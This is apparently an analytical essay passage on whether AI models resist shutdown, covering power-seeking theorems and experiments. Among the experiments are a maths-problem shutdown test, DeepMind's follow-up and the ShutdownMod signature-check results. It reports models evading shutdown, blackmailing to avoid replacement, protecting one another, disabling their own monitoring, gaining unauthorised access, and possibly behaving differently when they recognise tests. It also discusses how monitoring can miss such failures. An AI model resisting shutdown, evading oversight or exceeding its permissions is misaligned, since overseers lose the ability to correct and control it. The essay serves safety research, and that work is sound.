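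Prompts can change a model's choices by suggesting reasons for them. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) reports an experiment that gave 12 models four options in each dilemma, the original two and two added alternatives. The main prompt asked the models to consider ethics, feasibility and how well an option resolved the conflict. All 12 chose the added alternatives less often under a neutral prompt that left out these criteria than under either the main prompt or one that stressed resolving the conflict. An operator's instructions might change a model's choices about a shutdown button in the same way, so one set of preferences may not describe the model in every deployment.

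This experiment doesn't test Option Set Independence, because a model can switch to a better option without changing its preference between the original two. A test has to offer the same options in menus of different sizes. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) describes a suitable design, which offers actions based on six moral values singly, in pairs, in threes and all together.

### From stated preferences to behaviour

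The theorems concern preferences that determine what an agent does, while most of these experiments ask a model what it would prefer. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models' stated preferences affect how they act. They fitted utilities to the stated choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges compared the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

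When models worked for an outcome they ranked highly, their work beat work done for a low-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models could have done better, since work done after direct encouragement to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. They also did worse when the sponsor would fund something harmful. A ranking that predicts a model's answers to hypothetical questions may therefore have little influence on how hard it works.

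Evidence about models' preferences bears on the premise that an agent prefers the shutdown button either pressed or unpressed. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to future changes in their own values, and that the more a change would reverse their preferences, the more they disliked it. The researchers add that this doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes. Given Zhou and Ackerman's result, a model that says it would rather stay on won't necessarily give anything up to stay on. Cullen and colleagues' experiments are more informative because they let language models sacrifice points to influence shutdown, which is closer to tampering.

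### Does training for competence enforce the conditions?

There is a good argument that competent systems will come to meet most of the theorems' assumptions, even if today's models don't. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with A, a trader can sell it C, then B, then A again. The agent then has what it started with, minus $3. Training that rewards an agent for how much money it ends up with would discourage such choices.

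Much training uses a single numerical reward. The best policy for such a reward ranks lotteries by expected reward, so it satisfies Completeness, Transitivity and Better Chances. An agent that never looked ahead would do badly at most long tasks, so training should also favour Backward Induction.

Training corrects an inconsistency only if it lowers reward in situations that arise during training. Training doesn't, for example, exploit a model's inconsistent preferences between jokes through repeated trades that drain its money. Even if someone tried to exploit an agent with incomplete preferences, it could avoid losses by sticking to a plan, so training pushes less strongly towards Completeness than towards planning ahead. Developers can also deliberately train against Completeness, as Cullen and colleagues did. Some newer training methods don't assume transitive preferences. According to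 *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), no study had yet applied standard economic tests of consistent choice to models trained with these methods.

The evidence on whether more capable models are more consistent is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that consistency rose with scale. On Ajayi and colleagues' ladders, however, GPT-5.4 Mini scored 74.3% for consistency and the larger GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% when both could reason. Ajayi and colleagues point out that developers often train small models to imitate large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Reasoning raised the score in five of the six models they tested with and without it. The largest gain was in GPT-5.4 Nano, from 25.3% to 58.2%. The exception was GLM-4.5-Hybrid, which fell from 79.5% to 70.7%. Most agents now reason before acting, so experiments with reasoning switched off, such as Wasson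 and colleagues', may understate how consistent agents are.

Of the theorems' assumptions, Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation gets the least support from training for competence. An agent can be excellent at its job and still dislike interfering with its off switch, and safety training aims to produce that dislike. Suppose we were 99% sure of each of the other six claims but only 50% sure of this one. The chance that at least one claim is false would then be at most 56% with no assumption about dependence, and 53% if the claims are independent. Nearly all of that chance would come from this condition, which none of these studies of consistency measures.

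### Krakovna and Kramar's theorem

Another approach builds training into the theorem. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) argued that for most reward functions, the best policy tends to keep options open, which usually means staying on. But developers don't choose reward functions at random, and a trained agent may not pursue its training reward. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore considered only goals consistent with training.

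The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the training levels always had a coin at the far end. An agent that ran to the end might have learned the goal of getting the coin or the goal of reaching the end, since both are compatible with its training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

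Krakovna and Kramar's theorem concerns an agent in a new situation from which it can't reach any state it saw in training. One action shuts the agent down, and the others lead to other states, including some it can return to repeatedly. They also assume that no state has a negative reward and that the agent gives enough weight to later rewards.

Suppose an agent can either shut down for a one-time reward of 50 or stay forever in one of three other states, which give rewards of 1, 2 and 3 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying forever is worth ten times the reward per step, so the best alternative to shutdown is worth 30 and the agent shuts down. If the shutdown reward is swapped with that of any of the other three states, that state becomes worth 500 and the agent stays there. The agent visited none of these four states in training, so every swapped reward function is still compatible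 with its training.

Each compatible function that favours shutdown therefore has three variants that don't, and no two functions share a variant. With n suitable states instead of three, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible functions lead the agent to avoid shutdown. This minimum is 75% when n is 3 and 99% when n is 99.

Patience matters here, as it does in the Third Theorem. A state is suitable only if the agent's visits to it, with later ones discounted, add up to more than one. If the agent can reach a state only on every tenth step, its discounted visits add up to about 0.6 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 9.6 at 0.99, so only the more patient agent has a reason to keep returning. The result also depends on the ban on negative rewards. If shutdown cost 5 once and each other state cost 1 per step, the agent would shut down because that would cost less than continuing, and swapping the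 rewards wouldn't change that.

This conclusion is about most compatible functions, so one goal that favours shutdown doesn't refute it, whereas a single useful, neutral agent that met the conditions of a no-go theorem would refute that theorem. To conclude that a trained agent will probably avoid shutdown, Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training is equally likely to produce any of the compatible functions, which is one of the simplifying assumptions they would like later work to relax.

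### Are compatible goals equally likely?

Thorstad considers this assumption implausible. Suppose you come across someone's pet albino snake, unattended. You could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. You have probably never been in this situation, but you will almost certainly walk away, and thinking of more ways to misuse the snake doesn't make that less likely. Thorstad argues that AI models similarly learn general concepts such as theft, so a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. It may also have learned to honour shutdown requests in general.

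The objection applies to the swap step in the proof. Krakovna and Kramar give every state its own reward, so changing the reward of a new state doesn't affect the rewards of the old ones. But if the agent's goal instead penalised disobeying an order wherever that happened, making disobedience attractive in a new state would require changing the penalty everywhere. The changed goal would no longer explain the agent's behaviour in training, so it would not belong to the compatible set, and the swap would fail.

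Like Nayebi's argument about the OFF action, the theorem includes no request to shut down, so an agent that stays on may only be continuing its work. The new situation could include a request, but the proof does not use it.

One reply is that the conclusion doesn't need exactly equal probabilities. Suppose training makes each function that favours shutdown w times as likely as each one that doesn't. The probability that the agent avoids shutdown is then at least

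n / (n + w).

With 100 suitable states, a bias of 10 to 1 in favour of shutdown still leaves a 91% chance that the agent avoids it. The bias must exceed 100 to 1 for shutdown to be the more likely outcome. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) also showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that such results extend well beyond agents that choose optimally, but this doesn't establish which goals training favours.

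But a bias of 100 to 1 or more is entirely possible if models learn general concepts. Someone who respects other people's property doesn't have a small fixed chance of stealing a snake in each possible way, so the number of alternatives is a poor guide to probability. Thorstad is right that the theorem adds little evidence without a separate argument about what models learn.

A better reply is that training does have strong biases, but they may not favour the goal that people intended. In CoinRun, the agent learned a simple, general goal rather than a random one from all those compatible with its training. It pursued that goal competently in new levels, but it wasn't the intended goal. Similarly, if an agent always stopped when asked during training but never had a way to continue, it might have learned to respect requests to stop, or to stop only when it can't continue. Both goals would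 fit its training equally well.

Thorstad accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests and that adding more could make models safer. In CoinRun, training on levels with the coin in other places would have ruled out the unintended goal. The equivalent training for shutdown would have to include requests that the agent could have evaded.

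## How far a failure in one trained model generalises

Researchers can test a trained model directly by giving it a chance to evade a shutdown request and recording what it does. Several teams have done this with language models since 2025, and some of the models resisted. People cite the results in support of four claims, which need increasingly demanding evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
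|---|---|
| A trained model can resist shutdown | One case that clearly counts as resistance |
| This model resists in this setting | Repeated runs of the same test, which give a rate |
| Models often resist | Many models and settings that resemble those in actual use |
| Models resist for a particular reason | Tests that change the supposed cause and keep everything else the same |

An experiment can establish a claim near the top of the table but give little support to those below it. Carey's formal cases don't establish any of the claims, because nobody trained the robots in those games.

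### A list of maths problems

Thorstad considers an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance so far. The researchers asked thirteen leading models to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the model saw a notice that its next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

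That establishes that trained models can resist shutdown and that these three did so in this test. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the researchers had asked the models to complete a task and given them no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

How often the models resisted shutdown depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. When the user's prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the prompt made clear that it should accept shutdown even if this interrupted its task, and to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Any claim about how often Grok 4 resists shutdown, even on this one task, therefore has to specify the instructions.

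Thorstad also describes a follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in which clearer instructions removed the behaviour entirely. They ran their own version of the test 1,000 times with each of several prompts on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model:

| What the prompt said about shutdown | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
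| Shutdown takes precedence, and the model should accept it by asking for the next problem | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time with the two clearest prompts, in tests of 500 runs.

A rate of resistance depends on how resistance is defined as well as on the prompt. The DeepMind team counted a run as a failure unless the model asked for the next problem immediately, so even pausing to save answers was a failure. Schlatter and colleagues counted only models that succeeded in carrying on. The figure of 7% for Gemini therefore doesn't show that it is at least as resistant as o3, and Schlatter and colleagues had found it less resistant.

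### Finishing the task or surviving

To check whether a desire to survive explained the models' behaviour in the maths test, the DeepMind team sent the shutdown request only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. Submitting the answers removed any task-related reason to resist, but a model that valued staying on for its own sake would have had as much reason as before. Threatening to wipe and replace the models made no difference either. These results are strong evidence against a powerful survival drive in this setting, though the models could still have a weak one that clear instructions override.

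Confusion about the shutdown notice may also explain Gemini's failures. With the original prompt, its written reasoning in about a third of failures included speculation that the notice was part of the puzzle. When the prompt warned of the notice, Gemini failed less often, but 89% of its failures included this speculation. The team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a wish to survive.

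A member of Schlatter's team replied that the team had never claimed the models had a survival drive. Both teams thought the models were largely trying to finish the task. The member added that Schlatter's team had tried very similar instructions and some models still resisted. The DeepMind team had tested some of the other team's clarified prompts in its version of the experiment and found them less effective than its own.

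People disagree about how reassuring this explanation is. Thornley's theorems don't assume that agents want to survive. The fact-finder in the Third Theorem avoids shutdown only because it can find more facts if it keeps running, and a model that carries on to finish its maths may be doing something similar. Critics of the DeepMind analysis made a similar point in an online discussion. Its defenders answered that if the goal comes from the prompt, the prompt can also include an instruction that accepting shutdown matters more.

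That answer works well for goals that users supply, but it may not apply to goals that a model acquired in training. To find out, researchers would need to test models whose training gave them a goal that conflicts with shutdown. Biyani and colleagues suggest running their shutdown tests on models deliberately trained to be misaligned, and on models told to pursue goals of their own choosing.

Conflicting instructions also don't explain all the results in the blackmail scenario that Lynch and colleagues (2025) built. In one version, they gave the models no explicit goal and said that the replacement model had the same priorities, but most models still resorted to blackmail. Warning the models against harmful behaviour didn't eliminate it. Lynch and colleagues suspected a mixture of causes, including a wish for self-preservation, poor reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of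 the set-up. Clear instructions removed resistance in the maths test but not in the blackmail scenario, so a developer can't assume that a prompt that works in one setting will work in another.

Observing a behaviour often isn't enough to explain it. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study in which models acted to preserve one another. The researchers thought the models might be imitating the way people protect others, might be averse to harming other agents, or might have something resembling solidarity. Any of these would lead a model to protect another, so counting how often models do so doesn't show which explanation is right. The same difficulty arises outside experiments. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which agents doing routine work weakened its safety monitoring, and that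 the company had no satisfying explanation for them.

### From a few models to models in general

Thorstad gives four reasons not to draw broad conclusions from the maths test. The models were not doing anything that could cause significant harm. The test was one study of one task. The behaviour came largely from Grok 4, which people already considered unusually risky. And the DeepMind team had shown that clearer instructions could remove the behaviour.

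One case is enough to show that trained models can resist shutdown, so none of these reasons casts doubt on that claim. The strongest objection to the claim that models often resist is that the evidence comes from a single task, and more runs of that task wouldn't answer it. The DeepMind team's results make it unlikely that the resistance came from a quirk in one team's code, but they used nearly the same task.

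The objection about Grok 4 is weaker, because it applies only when the prompt asks models to comply. Without that request, the three most capable of the thirteen models, which came from two companies, resisted in nearly every run. Thirteen models are still too few to show how common this resistance is. Even if they were a random sample of all models, which they weren't, the share of models that resist as often as these three could be anywhere from about 5% to 54%.

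How hard the researchers looked also matters, as the reply from Schlatter's team acknowledged. If a model resists in 1% of possible settings, someone who tries 200 settings at random has an 87% chance of finding resistance at least once, while someone who tries two has a 2% chance. Schlatter and colleagues reportedly found resistance in about the second setting they tried, which makes it less likely that they found a rare exception after a long search. But people looking for resistance don't choose settings at random, so this early success is weak evidence about ordinary use.

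To estimate how often models resist, one needs a sample of settings that nobody chose because they produced resistance. The ShutdownMod tests by Biyani and colleagues, which insert shutdown requests into records of software work, come closer to this. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check whether the request has a valid signature. The records come from three collections:

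- SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problems in software projects.
- Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands.
- SWE-chat, which records developers' sessions with an AI coding assistant.

The researchers took 50 tasks or sessions from each collection and tested each wording of the request at ten points in each record. They blocked any commands the models tried to run, so the results show what a model tried to do next but not whether it would have stayed off.

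With so many tests, the failure rates for these models, tasks and wordings are fairly precise. But for generalising to other models, the sample size is seven. The overall failure rate on Terminal-Bench was 3.6%, but Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro accounted for more than three quarters of the failures, so a different choice of seven models could easily have given a much lower or higher average.

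Biyani and colleagues had earlier run the same requests without a signature check, when the models had no way to tell whether a request was genuine. They also hid 32 unauthorised shutdown requests in files and other data that each model read during its work. A model that stopped in response to one of these had made a mistake. These are the results on Terminal-Bench:

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without check | Stopped by a hidden request |
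|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 was the most obedient model when it could check the signature on a shutdown request and the third least obedient when it couldn't. It was also very hard to stop with a hidden request, so much of its disobedience may have been caution about messages of unknown origin. Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom ignored a genuine request, but anyone who could plant text in its files could usually stop it. A low rate of resistance may partly reflect a readiness to obey anyone, so a developer wouldn't necessarily prefer a model with Gemini's record.

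The tests without the signature check also had no trusted operator and no reminder about verification in the request, and the researchers tested one point in each record instead of ten. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the change came from the check. In 77% of the failures without it, on the two collections where the researchers tried this, the model carried on with its task without explicitly refusing to stop.

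As in the maths test, wording mattered a great deal. Without the check, models on Terminal-Bench failed to stop in 31.1% of tests when the request mentioned that they had nearly used up their budget of tokens, the units of text they process. They failed in only 3.1% when the request came from a human overseer. Some models may have read the budget warning as a reason to hurry. In one test with a signature check, Kimi K3 responded by planning to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

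The timing of the request also mattered, but the direction of the effect varied. With the check available, DeepSeek's failure rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% near the start of the record to 6.1% near the end. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because it described the request as suspicious less often. Interrupting Qwen only near the start would have given a failure rate about seven times as high as interrupting it only near the end.

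The researchers also had another AI model label the reasons that models gave for not stopping. On SWE-bench, the models gave no reason in 52% of failures. On Terminal-Bench, they expressed doubts about the request in 39% of failures. Most of these doubts came from Qwen, and few of the models that expressed them had used the signature check. On SWE-chat, the models put the task first in 26% of their explanations. In another 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing, which looks more like a mistake about the procedure than resistance. Biyani and colleagues caution that these labels don't establish why a model acted as it did.

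These results modestly support the claim that several current models sometimes fail to stop when asked, in more than one kind of software work. They don't support the claim that models in general often resist, at least when a model can check who is asking. The newer models from OpenAI and xAI, whose earlier models resisted most in the maths test, almost always stopped when they could check the signature. Because the tests differ, this doesn't prove that the models improved, but it is a reason not to assume that the rates of around 90% apply to later models.

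### What an absence of failures shows

When Grok 4.6 had no way to check the signature, it still stopped in all 300 of its tests on SWE-bench. To see what such a record shows, suppose that a model fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n.

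If a model completes 300 runs without a failure, the upper bound on its true failure rate is about 1%, because a higher rate would give less than a 5% chance of a clean record. The DeepMind team's 1,000 clean runs with Gemini give a bound of about 0.3%.

The bound assumes independent trials, but Grok's 300 tests were not entirely independent because they used six wordings on each of 50 tasks. If a model that stops on a task with one wording always stops with the others, there are only 50 independent trials, and the bound rises to 5.8%. The correct figure probably lies between the two. Biyani and colleagues calculated their uncertainty ranges by repeatedly resampling the tasks. When there are no failures, this method gives a range from 0% to 0%, which they warn doesn't establish that there is no risk.

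The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. Grok had no failures in 300 tests on SWE-bench, but it failed 22 of 300 tests (7.3%) on Terminal-Bench, with the same six requests and again without a signature check. The bound calculated from SWE-bench is correct for that kind of work, but it doesn't cover how Grok responds when it is typing commands in a terminal.

Even a correct bound may be too high to be useful. A failure rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million shutdown requests. A developer would need about three million independent trials without a failure to bring the upper bound down to one in a million. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on an off switch in an emergency, because nobody can stage millions of realistic emergencies.

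How much a clean record in shutdown tests should reassure us depends on what we suspected beforehand. If we suspected that a model resists 10% of shutdown requests, 30 clean trials would be strong evidence against this, because such a model would pass them all only about 4% of the time. But if we suspected that it resists only when it has a lot to gain, passing tests in which it has little to gain would be no evidence against this, because we would expect it to pass them all anyway.

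A model might also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose it always stops in tests it recognises, and it recognises 95% of them. Only 15 of 300 clean trials would then be informative about its behaviour elsewhere, and the upper bound on its failure rate in situations it doesn't recognise as tests would be about 18%.

Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to judge how likely each of their transcripts was to come from a test. After the shutdown request, the SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench transcripts averaged 0.95 and 0.98 out of 1. SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.43 before the request and 0.79 after it, so the judges found them no more test-like than transcripts known to come from real use, which scored 0.81.

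The overall failure rate was lower on SWE-chat than on Terminal-Bench, even though SWE-chat's tests were harder to recognise. This suggests that recognising the tests didn't greatly reduce the models' resistance, but the evidence is weak because the tasks and scoring rules also differed. The judges also weren't the models being tested, and those models may notice different clues.

### Whether current methods would find a problem

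The calculation assumes that the researchers notice every failure, but nobody knows exactly what share they notice. If they notice only half, and have seen none in 300 trials, the upper bound doubles to about 2%.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example unrelated to shutdown. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Staff later found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

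Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about eight per billion, which is a misleading estimate of how often such models misbehave, because all four occurred in tests built by a single partner, where a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. The rate in those tests must have been far higher, and the models may have had no comparable opportunity in most of the other transcripts. Similarly, a developer could make a model's shutdown record look excellent by counting millions of sessions in which nobody asked it to stop.

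Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines four kinds of evidence to conclude that the models it covers are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. The company draws on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, an examination of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. It judges that each makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger overall conclusion depends on how likely all four are to be misleading at the same time.

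Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is badly misaligned. Suppose each of the four kinds of evidence always looks reassuring when a model is sound, and looks reassuring half the time when it isn't. If the four are independent and all look reassuring, the chance of misalignment falls to about 0.7%. If they always give the same result as each other, it falls only to about 5.3%.

A model that recognised tests and behaved differently in them could undermine several kinds of evidence at once. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its assessment, along with the possibility that misalignment confined to particular contexts is harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The shutdown experiments are a reason to take the second possibility seriously, because the same model can stop reliably in one setting and carry on in another.

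METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

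Reviewers in this position can find weak steps in an argument. But if the company's own tests missed a failure, the report won't mention it, and the reviewers have no other records to search. Wider access can help even before the reviewers start work. While gathering material to share with METR, Anthropic's staff found the transcripts that their first search for security incidents had missed.
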